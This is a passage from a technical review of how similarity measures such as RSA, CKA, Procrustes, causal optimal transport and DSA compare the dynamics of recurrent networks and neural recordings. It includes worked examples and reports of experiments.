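Nejatbakhsh and colleagues give equations for a two-unit version. The table shows how the first unit changes without input, what input it needs to stay at 1.83 (one of the first system's two stable states), and what a small push would do.

| System | Rate of change of x₁ | Input needed to stay at 1.83 | After a small push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stable states | 2x₁ − 0.6x₁³ | 0 | Returns to 1.83 |
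| Line attractor | 0 | 0 | Stays where the push left it |
| Single stable point | −0.5x₁ | 0.91 | Returns to 1.83 while the input lasts |

If all input stopped, the first two systems would retain the choice and the last would drift back to zero. The average trajectory does not show this difference. Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 networks of each type with varying parameters, and Procrustes distances between the average trajectories did not clearly separate the types.

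### Why the inputs can always compensate

In a linear system, this kind of tuning is always possible. Let

x(t) = Ax(t−1) + b(t) + noise,

where A describes the recurrent connections, b(t) is the input and the noise averages zero. Taking the average over runs gives m(t) = Am(t−1) + b(t). Now choose any matrix A and any target trajectory m(t), start the system at m(0), and set

b(t) = m(t) − Am(t−1).

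If the average is on target at time t−1, the next average is Am(t−1) + m(t) − Am(t−1) = m(t), so it is also on target at time t. The same argument applies at every later step, so the average follows the whole trajectory for any matrix A.

For a single unit that follows the path 0, 1, 2, the inputs are:

| Time step | Average state | Input if A = 1 | Input if A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
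| 2 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

The unit with A = 1 keeps its full state from one step to the next and needs the same input each time. Because the unit with A = 0.5 loses half its state at each step, it needs extra input to compensate. If the input stops after step 2, the averages, which matched until then, become 2 for the first unit and 1 for the second.

The same method works for a nonlinear rule f as long as the input is added to f's output. The required input is then m(t) minus the average of f(x(t−1)) over runs.

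No comparison of average trajectories can tell such systems apart, even if it takes the order of the time steps into account, because their averages are identical. For example, estimating a rule of change from the averages 0, 1, 2 would give the same rule for both units. The failure is therefore not specific to RSA, SVCCA and CKA, and does not arise only because they ignore time order.

The missing information is in the fluctuations. Let e(t) = x(t) − m(t) be the deviation of one run from the average. Subtracting the equation for the average from the equation for x(t) removes the input:

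e(t) = Ae(t−1) + noise.

A run that is 0.4 above the average at step 1 will, on average, still be 0.4 above it at step 2 if A = 1, but only 0.2 above it if A = 0.5. To see this difference, we need to follow individual runs from one step to the next. Averaging discards the individual runs, and a score that ignores transitions does not follow them between steps. Individual runs are not enough without the transitions, because Nejatbakhsh and colleagues also tuned the noise so that the spread around the average matched at every time step. Measures that use both individual runs and their transitions can separate the three systems.

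Averaging can also hide what a nonlinear system does. If 80% of runs in the system with two stable states end at 1.83 and 20% end at −1.83, the average settles at about 1.1, a value where no single run would stay.

### How often this matters

The three systems needed different inputs, tuned to make their trajectories match. Researchers who compare artificial networks usually give them the same input, which makes an accidental match much less likely. With the inputs 1 and 1, the unit with A = 1 reaches 2 and the unit with A = 0.5 reaches 1.5, so their trajectories differ. A network can learn to rescale its input, but a single input weight cannot turn the sequence 1, 1 into 1, 1.5, which the second unit would need to match the first. A network with more units might be able to.

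The problem is more serious for brains, because researchers rarely know all the inputs to the area they record. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* could not determine from its analyses of neural recordings whether context changed the recurrent dynamics or the sensory input that reached them. The study suggests recording large populations simultaneously and estimating the dynamics from those data. However, fluctuations will not always distinguish the two explanations, because the equation for e(t) assumes that the input is the same in every run. If the input varies from run to run and changes slowly, its correlation over time could be mistaken for an effect of the recurrent connections.

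### What geometry does show

Neither error means that geometry is irrelevant to computation. Ostojic and Fusi (2023) review model networks in which the geometry of activity is related to the computation they perform, in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) argue for this relationship in recurrent networks, in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*. They calculate how far a network's state moves when one of its input variables changes slightly, and follow this sensitivity over time.

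In one experiment, a network received two noisy inputs and had to report the sign of whichever one the context made relevant. At first, its state was about equally sensitive to both. By the time of the decision, it had lost almost all sensitivity to the irrelevant input and become more sensitive to the relevant one near the boundary between positive and negative.

Dynamics can produce such a change even in a simple linear system. Suppose the system adds up a constant relevant input perfectly but loses half of the accumulated irrelevant input at each step. After ten steps, raising the relevant input by 1 moves the state by 10, while raising the irrelevant input by 1 moves it by about 2. Time-resolved RSA could detect this because conditions that differ only in the irrelevant input would become closer together relative to conditions that differ in the relevant input.

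Pellegrino and Chadwick found a similar effect in a network that had to remember two angles and report them in order. During the delay, its states formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one direction around it for each angle. During recall, the network compressed the torus along the direction for the angle it was not reporting.

They also prove that if m numbers are enough to describe every possible input sequence, the states of a system with a fixed starting state lie on a surface of at most m + 1 dimensions, with time as the extra dimension. For a decision task with two input variables, this means at most three dimensions, whatever the weights. Two networks can therefore both have low-dimensional activity simply because they do the same simple task, which limits what we can conclude from similar shapes.

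Pellegrino and Chadwick acknowledge that different networks can produce the same geometry, but leave open whether they perform different computations. The three accumulators suggest that they can, at least if we count how a system would respond to a push or to the loss of its input as part of its computation. But when Qian and Pehlevan forced networks to have different activity, the networks' fixed points changed too. Geometry and dynamics are linked in practice, but not closely enough to infer one from the other.

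The parts of the geometry that dominate a similarity score may also not be the ones that most influence a network's output. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied linear networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. Networks with small weights held the number in one persistent direction of activity. Those optimised for low total activity passed it along a chain of directions and amplified it just before the output was due. In the chain-like networks, the directions with the most variance were not those that most influenced the output.

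A chain of three units shows why. Suppose the first unit receives 0.01 times the number, and each later unit multiplies the previous one's activity by ten. The last unit then outputs the number at the third step. It accounts for just over 99% of the variance, so SVCCA with its usual cut-off would discard the other two units. But adding only 0.01 to the first unit's activity at the first step would change the output by 1. Qian and Pehlevan also found that the most activity-efficient networks were the most sensitive to noise, so a brain is unlikely to use such an extreme solution. They report that an intermediate solution best reproduced a similar mismatch seen in premotor cortex.

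The right measure depends on the question, and the Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* also discusses how to choose a method that captures the computations researchers care about. If we want to know whether another brain area could use the same weights to read the three bits from two flip-flop networks, after a rotation, we should compare the networks' geometry. The differences between architectures are then a real finding instead of a false negative. If we want to know whether the networks would still hold their bits after a disturbance, we need to compare their dynamics. Ostrow and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure when testing a model against brain data. When the two disagree on a pair of artificial networks, the positions and stability of the fixed points may explain why.

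## Comparing the statistics of whole trajectories

The three accumulators had the same average trajectory, but their individual runs varied around it differently. Several measures keep the geometric approach and capture some of these differences, but they need more data.

### One dissimilarity matrix per time step

Time-resolved RSA computes a separate dissimilarity matrix for each time step, with one row per stimulus. In the version that *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) describes, each entry is a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing two stimuli using the MEG signal at that moment. Correlating each matrix with a model's matrix gives a curve that shows when the brain activity has the structure the model specifies.

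However, time-resolved RSA doesn't relate the matrix at one time step to the matrix at the next. Suppose one network's state stays constant after each stimulus, while another network starts from the same states and rotates them by 10 degrees at every step. Rotation preserves distances, so the two networks' matrices are identical at every time step, and time-resolved RSA can't distinguish the constant states from the rotating ones.

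*Visualizing Representational Dynamics with Multidimensional Scaling Alignment* (2019) mentions an alternative that would distinguish the two networks, a single matrix of distances between all pairs of states, where each state is the response to one stimulus at one time step. The distance between a stimulus's states at two times is zero in the network at rest and usually nonzero in the rotating network. But with 92 images and 100 time steps, the matrix has about 42 million distinct distances, many of them between nearly identical neighbouring states.

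Time-Series RSA, from *Long-Range Feedback Spiking Network Captures Dynamic and Static Representations* (2023), is meant to preserve temporal relationships in responses to movies. It correlates the activity at each time step with the activity at every later step and joins the results into one list. This list contains each pair of time steps once, so it is the upper triangle of an ordinary RSA matrix with time steps as samples. Correlating two such lists therefore has the same weaknesses as ordinary RSA on a trajectory, including that the result doesn't change if the time steps are reordered in the same way for both systems.

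### Comparing across time lags

Dynamic RSA compares the matrix for each time step in one system with the matrices for all time steps in the other. *Predictive neural representations of naturalistic dynamic input* (de Vries and Wurm, 2023) introduced the method to test whether the brain represents events before they happen. De Vries and Wurm recorded MEG from 22 people who watched each of 14 five-second ballet videos about 36 times. The 14 videos gave 91 pairwise distances at each of 500 time points. They computed matching distances from the videos, using features such as pixel brightness, the apparent motion of each pixel, and the dancer's posture and movement.

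The similarity at each lag was the average over all pairs of time points that far apart. Brain activity lags behind the stimulus if it best matches the video from, say, 100 ms earlier, and anticipates the stimulus if it best matches the video from 100 ms later.

Plain correlation can produce this second result without any prediction. Suppose the dancer in every video swings one arm once per second, but starts at a different point in the swing. The arm's position in video i is sin(2πt + φ_i), and its velocity is 2π cos(2πt + φ_i), which is 2π times its position 250 ms later. The distances between the videos in current velocity are therefore proportional to their distances in position 250 ms later. A brain area that encoded only the current velocity would seem to predict posture perfectly. It would also match the posture 250 ms earlier, because shifting by half a cycle reverses the sign of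 every position and leaves the distances unchanged.

De Vries and Wurm deal with this by using regression to predict the 91 neural distances from the tested feature, while including the other nine models (one of them for eye position) at every time point. They also include the tested feature at distant times, where it shares less than 10% of its variance with its current state. This gives more than 1,800 predictors for 91 values, too many for ordinary regression, so they reduce the predictors to 75 principal components and convert the result back into a weight for the tested feature. In tests on artificial data generated from a single feature, the method recovered that feature and largely removed the others. Two versions of partial correlation did worse and sometimes produced large spurious negative values.

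The position of the peaks also depended on how the 14 videos happened to line up. To reduce this effect, the researchers cut a random three-second segment from each video, repeated the analysis 1,000 times with new segments, and averaged the results.

Brain activity matched the direction of pixel motion about 110 ms before the motion occurred. It matched the dancer's movement about 200 ms ahead when the movement was described from the viewer's angle, and about 500 ms ahead when it was described independently of viewpoint. It matched pixel brightness with a delay of about 110 ms. The regression did not fully separate movement from acceleration, but acceleration explained little of the brain data, so it is unlikely to account for the result.

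Dynamic RSA thus shows when two systems make the same distinctions, but not how one state leads to the next. Because it averages over repetitions, it also discards the fluctuations that distinguish the three accumulators.

### Adding the spread around the average

The stochastic shape distance compares both the average state and the spread of runs around it. Let m(t) be the average at time t and P(t) the covariance matrix of the deviations from it. The squared distance is

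d² = min over orthogonal Q of Σ_t [(2 − α)‖m_x(t) − Qm_y(t)‖² + αB²(P_x(t), QP_y(t)Qᵀ)].

The number α, between 0 and 2, sets how much the spread counts. At 0, the formula gives the Procrustes distance between the averages, up to a constant factor, and at 2 it compares only the covariances. B is the Bures distance, the smallest value of ‖P_x^(1/2) − P_y^(1/2)U‖ over all orthogonal U. For a single unit, it is the difference between the two standard deviations. The same rotation Q applies at every time step, so this distance does distinguish a resting network from a rotating one.

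*Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* applied this metric to trajectories by treating each time step as a separate condition. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues explain why this can work. In a linear system, deviations follow e(t) = Ae(t−1) + noise. If we multiply each side by its own transpose and average over runs, the cross terms vanish, because new noise is independent of past deviations. This leaves

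P(t) = AP(t−1)Aᵀ + S(t),

where S(t) is the covariance of the noise. The input b(t) does not appear, so tuning it can't hide a difference in A.

The two units from the earlier example have A = 1 and A = 0.5, and their inputs make both averages follow 0, 1, 2. If every run starts at exactly 0 and each step adds noise with variance 1, both units have variance 1 after the first step. After the second step, the variance is 1 + 1 = 2 for the unit with A = 1 and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 for the unit with A = 0.5. The Procrustes distance between the averages is zero, but the stochastic shape distance with α = 1 is √2 − √1.25, or about 0.30.

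This comparison works only if the two systems have the same noise. If we raise the second unit's noise variance at step 2 from 1 to 1.75, its total variance also becomes 2 and the distance falls to zero. In general, we can match any sequence of covariances P(t) by setting the noise covariance to S(t) = P(t) − AP(t−1)Aᵀ, provided S(t) is a valid covariance matrix. This condition makes noise harder to tune than input. For example, a unit with A = 1 can't reproduce a variance that shrinks over time, because its noise would need a negative variance.

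The relation between successive deviations is what remains. Multiplying e(t) by e(t−1)ᵀ and averaging gives

P(t, t−1) = AP(t−1).

For the tuned pair, the covariance between steps 1 and 2 is 1 for the first unit and 0.5 for the second. If P(t−1) is invertible, we can solve this equation for A, so no choice of input or independent noise can hide the difference.

### Matching runs without using the future

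Nejatbakhsh and colleagues include these covariances between different times in their causal optimal transport distance. Optimal transport takes a large set of runs from each system and pairs each run in one set with a run in the other so that the average squared distance between paired runs is as small as possible. The causal version also requires the pairing at each moment to depend only on what has happened so far.

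Two single units, each followed for two steps, show what the rule does. The first takes a small random value with standard deviation ε at step 1, which is multiplied by σ/ε at step 2, giving it standard deviation σ. The second is zero at step 1 and takes a random value with standard deviation σ at step 2. The first could be a neuron whose activity ramps up, and the second a neuron that is silent until the last step. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues illustrate the example with σ = 1.5 and ε = 0.5.

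Without the rule, we can pair runs that end at the same value. The partners then differ only at step 1, and the distance is ε, or 0.5. The stochastic shape distance is also 0.5. But this pairing requires knowing at step 1 where the silent unit will jump. Under the causal rule, the ramping unit's final value is already settled at step 1, while the jump depends on chance at step 2, so the partners' final values are independent. Their average squared difference is 2σ², and the distance is √(2σ² + ε²), or about 2.18. (Nejatbakhsh and colleagues print √(σ² + ε²), but their calculation uses a matrix factor that doesn't reproduce the first unit's covariance. Their conclusion still holds.)

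If we reverse both recordings in time, the causal distance falls to 0.5. It therefore depends on the order of the time steps, unlike RSA, SVCCA, CKA, Procrustes distance and the stochastic shape distance.

For N units and T time steps, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Stack the states of each run into one list of NT numbers and compute its NT × NT covariance matrix C. The blocks on its diagonal are the matrices P(t), and the others are the covariances between different times.
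2. Factor C into LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. If w is a list of independent normal noise values in time order, m + Lw has the same mean and covariance as the original runs. The zeros ensure that later noise never affects an earlier state.
3. Drive both systems with the same noise. We may rotate the noise within each time step by an orthogonal matrix R_t, but we may not mix noise from different steps.
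4. Find the rotations that minimise

(2 − α) Σ_t ‖m_x(t) − Qm_y(t)‖² + α‖L_x − Q̄L_y diag(R₁, …, R_T)‖²,

where Q̄ applies the same rotation Q to every time step. The minimum is the squared distance.

For the tuned pair of units, the rows of L are (1, 0) and (1, 1) when A = 1, and (1, 0) and (0.5, 1.32) when A = 0.5. With α = 1, the causal distance is √(0.5² + 0.32²), or about 0.60, but the stochastic shape distance is zero.

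If the deviations at different times are uncorrelated, every off-diagonal block of C is zero, and so is every off-diagonal block of L. The minimisation then splits into a separate problem for each time step, whose solution is the Bures distance between P_x(t) and P_y(t), so the causal distance reduces to the stochastic shape distance.

Using the stochastic shape distance amounts to setting the covariances between time steps to zero. If the deviations are normally distributed, this means treating them as independent over time, which is the exact form the objection about independent samples takes for this distance. In a recurrent network, the covariances between time steps are the ones that contain A. Both distances still require separate runs to be independent.

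### Tests on simulated systems and image generators

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues first tested the distances on the three accumulators, with both input and noise tuned. Procrustes and the stochastic shape distance could not separate the accumulators, but the causal distance could. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares estimated rules of change, also separated them, but only with well-chosen settings.

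Two simpler tests used a single unit that keeps a fixed share of its value from one step to the next. In the first, that share ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the researchers adjusted the noise so that the variance was always 1. In the second, the share was always 0.3 and the noise level ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. They generated three sets of 1,000 ten-step runs for each setting and checked whether each distance separated the settings:

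| Distance | Different memory, same variance | Same memory, different noise |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | No | No |
| Stochastic shape distance | No | Yes |
| DSA | Yes | No |
| Causal optimal transport | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who wants to compare only the dynamics might prefer DSA's result in the last column. The causal distance combines differences in dynamics and noise into one number, so a large value doesn't show which one caused it.

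The next experiment used two systems to model the motor cortex, where activity that prepares a movement can build up along directions that don't drive the muscles. The first had two dimensions. It accumulated an input along a preparatory axis, then rotated a quarter turn onto a readout axis. The second contained only a noisy copy of the readout. Early activity predicts the later movement in the first system but not in the second.

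When the preparatory activity was large, every distance separated the two systems. Preparatory activity in real recordings is often small, so the researchers scaled it to 0.3 of its original size. This greatly reduced the Procrustes and stochastic shape distances, which fell towards zero as the scale shrank further. The causal distance and DSA hardly changed.

That sensitivity to weak activity is useful only if the recording has little enough noise. In the example of the ramping and silent units, reducing ε to 0.1 leaves the causal distance at about 2.12. But if we add independent measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to step 1 in both units, step 1 hardly predicts step 2, and the distance falls to about 0.30.

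The last experiment used two versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that turns random noise into an image step by step. Each combination of model and prompt is a noisy dynamical system. For each model, the researchers generated three sets of 60 trajectories for each of ten prompts, such as "bird" and "robot". They reduced the 16,384 dimensions of each trajectory to ten principal components, and the relative distances changed very little once they used more than six.

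The stochastic shape distance and the causal distance were both smaller between sets for the same prompt than between sets for different prompts. They also gave similar patterns for the two models, as one might expect, because the first model's training data were a subset of the second's. Procrustes and DSA showed neither result. Averaging had removed most of the relevant information, and images decoded from the average trajectories were nearly indistinguishable across prompts.

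This experiment supports including the spread around the average, but it doesn't specifically support including the covariances between times, because the stochastic shape distance did just as well without them. The researchers also judged the patterns by eye.

### Repeated runs and other costs

The causal distance requires many repeated runs. With 100 units and 50 time steps, C has 5,000 rows and about 12.5 million distinct entries. The 60 trajectories per set in the diffusion experiment span at most 59 dimensions after centring, so with ten components, six time steps already make the estimated matrix singular. Errors in so many estimates can produce a positive distance between two sets of runs from the same system. The distance between repeated sets, like the three per prompt, is therefore a necessary baseline. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues suggest reducing the number of runs needed by assuming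 something about the process, such as linear dynamics, but the result then depends on that assumption.

In an artificial network without noise, every run with the same input and starting state is identical, so C is zero and the distance reduces to Procrustes. To learn more than Procrustes already shows, a researcher would have to add noise or vary the starting states.

The causal distance also depends only on averages and covariances. Suppose one unit starts at 1 or −1 with equal probability and keeps that value, while another keeps a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their averages and covariances are the same at all times, so the causal distance between them is zero, even though one stores a binary choice and the other a continuous quantity.

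Finally, the recordings have to be time-locked, so two copies of one system that run at different speeds will generally have a positive distance.

### Time-resolved scores and the organisation of neurons

Adding time to a similarity score doesn't make it sensitive to how encoding is distributed across individual neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, criticise RSA and CKA for this insensitivity and also test several time-resolved measures. They arrange neurons so that those with similar responses are close together. In the mouse retina this arrangement forms clusters that correspond to known cell types, while in primary visual cortex it is continuous.

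Their controlled experiment used networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with an extra objective that grouped units by preferred digit. The extra objective greatly changed the arrangement of units compared with ordinary networks, but RSA rose only from 0.958 to 0.961 and CKA stayed at 0.976. The grouped networks were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred images. Each image produced a single response with no time course, so the experiment could not test the time-resolved measures.

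For those, the researchers selected about 100 neurons from a larger population in two ways and compared each selection with the whole. A spread-out selection took 50 widely separated neurons and one neighbour of each, while a clustered selection took ten neurons and nine neighbours of each. Apart from time-resolved RSA, the measures included speed profile correlation, which compares when activity changes quickly or slowly, and trajectory Procrustes, which aligns the path for each stimulus separately. The table gives some of the average scores, with the spread-out selection first:

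| Recording or model | Time-resolved RSA | Speed profile | Trajectory Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex, moving gratings | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural movie | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Mouse retina | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Network trained to predict neural activity | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
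| Vision transformer | 0.73 / 0.87 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.80 |

The two selections scored almost the same on the mouse recordings. The artificial networks showed larger differences, but in no consistent direction. A measure of the arrangement of neurons separated the selections in every setting, as expected, since the researchers had used that arrangement to choose the neurons.

These results are weak evidence that the time-resolved measures miss differences in dynamics. Both selections came from the same population and responded to the same stimuli, so they may well have followed the same trajectory. Rotation-invariant measures are also designed not to depend on how a trajectory is distributed across individual neurons. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that RSA, CKA and Procrustes were not intended to show that two systems have the same mechanism.

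The measures also use little temporal information. If we reorder the time steps of both systems in the same way, neither average time-resolved RSA nor trajectory Procrustes changes. The speed profile depends on which states are adjacent, but it records only the distance between them, not the direction of movement. Bertram and colleagues did not test the causal distance.

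## Comparing the rules of change: DSA, DFORM and CSA

A more direct way to compare two dynamical systems is to estimate the rule that takes each state to the next, and compare the rules instead of the states. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the rules from recordings of activity. DFORM works from a model's equations, and CSA tests specific ways of relabelling one system's states as the other's.

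### A linear rule for a nonlinear system

A recurrent network's rule of change is usually nonlinear, which makes it hard to compare with another network's. DSA approximates it with a linear rule, using Bernard Koopman's 1931 idea of following measurements of the state instead of the state itself. A measurement is any function that assigns a number to each state, such as the activity of unit 3 or the square of that activity. If the system moves from x to f(x), the Koopman operator turns the measurement u(x) into u(f(x)), its value one step later. This operation is linear even if f is not, because the future value of u + v is the future value of u plus the future value of v.

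For example, suppose a network has two units, where x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ at each step and x₂ becomes 0.8x₂ + x₁². The square makes the rule nonlinear. But if we add the measurement m = x₁², the rule for all three numbers is linear:

- x₁ becomes 0.5x₁
- x₂ becomes 0.8x₂ + m
- m becomes 0.25m

Most systems would need an infinite list of measurements, so a matrix fitted to data only approximates the Koopman operator.

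DSA uses past activity as its list. Suppose we record one unit of a steadily rotating system and get 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and so on. The value after 0 is sometimes 1 and sometimes −1, so the current value alone doesn't determine the next. But each value is the negative of the value two steps earlier, so a linear rule that uses the last two values predicts the series perfectly. A theorem by Takens shows that, under general conditions, enough delayed copies of a recording can reconstruct the full state of a system, including units we didn't record.

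### DSA step by step

1. Record both systems at regular intervals. They can have different numbers of units, runs and time steps.
2. Add the activity from previous time steps to each row. With ten units and 75 delays, each row has 750 entries.
3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the strongest r directions in each extended matrix, and scale them to the same length. The number r, called the rank, must be the same for both systems.
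4. Let v(t) be the position along these directions at time t. Use regression to find the r × r matrix A that best predicts v(t+1) as Av(t). This gives A_x for one system and A_y for the other.
5. Compute the distance

d = min over orthogonal C of ‖A_x − CA_yC⁻¹‖.

This resembles the Procrustes distance, except that C appears on both sides of A_y. To see why, suppose a system follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) and we rotate its states to y = Cx. Then

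y(t+1) = CAx(t) = CAC⁻¹y(t).

C⁻¹ rotates the state back to the original one, A advances it one step, and C rotates the result. Multiplying by C on the left alone would turn the arrows of the vector field without moving the points where they start. For example, if the rate of change is −x, every arrow points towards the origin. Turning each arrow by 180 degrees in place would make it point away, so the origin would change from an attractor to a point that repels all nearby states. If we turn the starting points by 180 degrees too, we get the original vector field back.

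Unlike the ordinary Procrustes problem, this one has no simple formula for the best C. Ostrow and colleagues search for it by gradient descent, which may stop before reaching the true minimum and so give too large a distance. Instead of the norm, they often report the angle between A_x and CA_yC⁻¹, treated as two lists of numbers. The angle ignores the overall size of the matrices, so it is zero for two single units with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.99, even though activity decays much more slowly in the second.

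DSA estimates the dependence between successive rows that inflates CKA. For the two unrelated networks of 50 units in which every unit has a coefficient of 0.9, the expected CKA over 1,000 time steps was 0.32. Without delays, DSA would fit a matrix close to 0.9I to each network and correctly rate them as similar, because they follow the same rule. Slow activity also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of each coefficient is √((1 − 0.9²)/1,000), or about 0.014, compared with 0.032 for independent rows.

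But each matrix has 2,500 coefficients, and their errors could add up to a distance of about 1, compared with a norm of 6.4 for 0.9I. A researcher should therefore measure the distance between two recordings of the same system before calling a distance large.

### Tests on systems with known dynamics

Ostrow and colleagues first applied DSA to their 240 flip-flop networks, whose architectures a classifier could identify from Procrustes distances. They reduced each network's activity to ten principal components and used 75 delays and a rank of 100. The DSA distances were all close to zero, and a classifier using them did little better than chance at identifying either the architecture or the activation function. These results agree with the earlier fixed-point analysis, but an insensitive measure would also have given small distances.

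The three decision systems with matching average trajectories are a necessary test of DSA. With 200 noisy runs per network, 100 delays and a rank of 50, DSA clearly separated the three types because it used individual runs instead of averages.

In the ring experiment, the same activity passed through a function that bent the ring into more dimensions. As the bending increased, the share of variance in the first two principal components fell from 99% to 30%, but the DSA distance from the least bent version hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.0175 across all runs and degrees of bending. Procrustes distance varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.13 even among runs with the same degree of bending.

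The researchers then cut the ring by removing neighbouring neurons. They described the size of the cut with α = 1 − c/l, where c is the number of neurons removed and l is how far the connections reach. The ring is complete at α = 1, and at α = 0 the gap is too wide for any connection to cross. The DSA distance from the network at α = 0 stayed near zero for most values of α, then jumped to almost π/2 as the ring closed. The jump came at about 0.9 instead of 1, so DSA grouped some cut rings, which are technically lines, with the complete ring. Ostrow and colleagues attribute the early jump to randomness in the data and the method. Another possible reason is that connections still bridge a small gap, so activity may be able to cross it.

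Both the delays and the fitted rule in DSA seem to be necessary. DSA gave a small distance between a simple recurrent network and a gated one that had both learned to produce sine waves. DSA without delays did not, and neither did Procrustes distance on delayed copies. This test used only one pair of networks.

DSA can also compare how networks learn, by treating each stage of training as a time step. Ostrow and colleagues used published statistics on the weights and activity of image classifiers trained with four learning rules. A linear classifier identified the learning rule from the DSA distances with 88.5% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a linear classifier in the original study. Each fitted matrix combined randomly selected training histories from several networks, which reduces noise. But matrices for the same rule may have shared some histories, so the test examples may not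 have been independent of the training examples. A second experiment avoided this problem by fitting each matrix to a single small network with its own random start. Accuracy was 89% after the researchers merged two closely related rules that DSA didn't separate.

### DSA and CKA on combined tasks

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, by Guilhot and colleagues, compares DSA with CKA and Procrustes distance on tasks that combine simpler ones. The full task was to compare two noisy inputs and, after a delay, choose the one with the lower average. The simpler tasks were to choose the higher input, the lower input, or the higher input after a delay. Driscoll and colleagues had found that networks solve such combined tasks by reusing the dynamics of the simpler ones.

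Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 networks in each of several ways and compared them with networks that had learned the full task directly. They expected similarity to be highest for networks pretrained on all the simpler tasks, lower for those pretrained on only some, and lowest for untrained networks. Only DSA gave this order. With CKA and Procrustes distance, none of the other groups differed significantly from the fully pretrained one.

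DSA was also the only measure by which networks with more similar dynamics had more similar accuracy, but this relation explained only about 12% of the variation. The evidence is weaker than the p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ suggests, because the 3,456 comparisons reused the same networks, at six stages of training. DSA also did not distinguish between different amounts of partial pretraining.

In a simpler test, the researchers added noise to the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. As they reduced the noise, DSA changed least, by 0.017, compared with 0.039 for Procrustes distance and 0.045 for CKA. They call this advantage very slight, and it may be even smaller because they had chosen DSA's delays to do well in this test. Of the three measures, DSA was the furthest from zero for two noisy copies of the same attractor, so its values have no obvious absolute meaning.

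They then applied DSA to Mamba, a newer type of network for sequences, and found little difference between the dynamics of untrained and fully pretrained networks. They suggest that Mamba learned these tasks mainly in the layers that read out its internal state. But the same groups showed highly significant differences under CKA and Procrustes distance. Training may have changed the geometry but not the dynamics, or DSA may have missed a change in the dynamics. This experiment can't distinguish the two.

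### Delays, rank, noise and cost

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues note that a linear fit can capture nonlinear dynamics only if the delays cover a long enough period, so users have to tune the delays. Ostrow and colleagues tried many settings on ten flip-flop networks. Predictions improved with more delays and a higher rank, then levelled off, so the exact choice mattered little for those networks. Guilhot and colleagues also report that other settings didn't change their results qualitatively. But good predictions for each system don't guarantee an accurate distance between two systems, so reporting distances for several settings would be sensible.

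In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) present fastDSA, which chooses the rank automatically. It keeps only the singular values above a threshold calculated from the median singular value and the shape of the matrix. When the researchers spread the three variables of the Lorenz system over 128 artificial channels, fastDSA correctly found a rank of 3 with moderate noise. With almost no noise, it tends to keep too many directions. Choosing the delays is still slow, and the researchers list this as an open problem.

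FastDSA also searches for C more efficiently. The original method keeps C an exact rotation or reflection at every step, whereas the recommended version of fastDSA lets C deviate slightly and repeatedly corrects it. In the ring experiments, fastDSA was at least 15 times as fast. To test accuracy, Behrad and colleagues used pairs of matrices that were exact rotations of each other, so their true distance was zero. None of the search methods found zero every time. A large distance can therefore result from a failed search, so researchers should repeat the search from several starting points.

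In the experiment that cut the ring, fastDSA detected the change even when the noise was stronger than the signal. A faster method that compares only the eigenvalues of the fitted matrices lost sensitivity as noise increased. It also struggled to separate two systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors, while fastDSA separated them well.

Whether that is an advantage depends on the question. Suppose one system follows the rule x₁ → 0.5x₁, x₂ → 0.9x₂ and another follows x₁ → 0.5x₁ + x₂, x₂ → 0.9x₂. Both have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.9, and an invertible linear map turns one into the other, so they are conjugate. No rotation does, and their matrices are still about 0.85 apart after the best one. An eigenvalue comparison correctly rates the systems as equivalent, but a researcher who cares how strongly activity can grow before it decays would still want to separate them.

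### Separating the network from its input

DSA treats a recording as if the system had produced it without external input. Two similar systems that receive different inputs may therefore appear different, as the Kempner Institute's InputDSA notes in its abstract.

A single unit shows why. Let x(t) = 0.5x(t−1) + u(t). If the inputs u are independent, regression gives the correct coefficient of 0.5. If the input changes slowly, with an autocorrelation coefficient of 0.9, the fitted coefficient becomes (0.5 + 0.9)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.97, although the unit is the same. With two delays, the fit is

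x(t) = 1.4x(t−1) − 0.45x(t−2).

This predicts the recording as well as possible, but a unit with a coefficient of 0.9 and an input with a coefficient of 0.5 would give the same equation. Therefore, no analysis of the activity's autocorrelation can determine which coefficient belongs to the unit.

InputDSA, which Huang, Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2025, solves this by including the recorded input s(t) in the regression. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) describes the fitted model as

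v(t+1) = Av(t) + Bs(t).

The method then compares the systems' controllability matrices, which contain B, AB, A²B and so on. These describe how a pulse of input affects the state at each subsequent step. Rotating the states by C turns these blocks into CB, CAB and CA²B. Because C appears only on the left, the ordinary Procrustes formula gives it without a long search. The distance splits into one part for the system's own dynamics and another for how inputs enter it.

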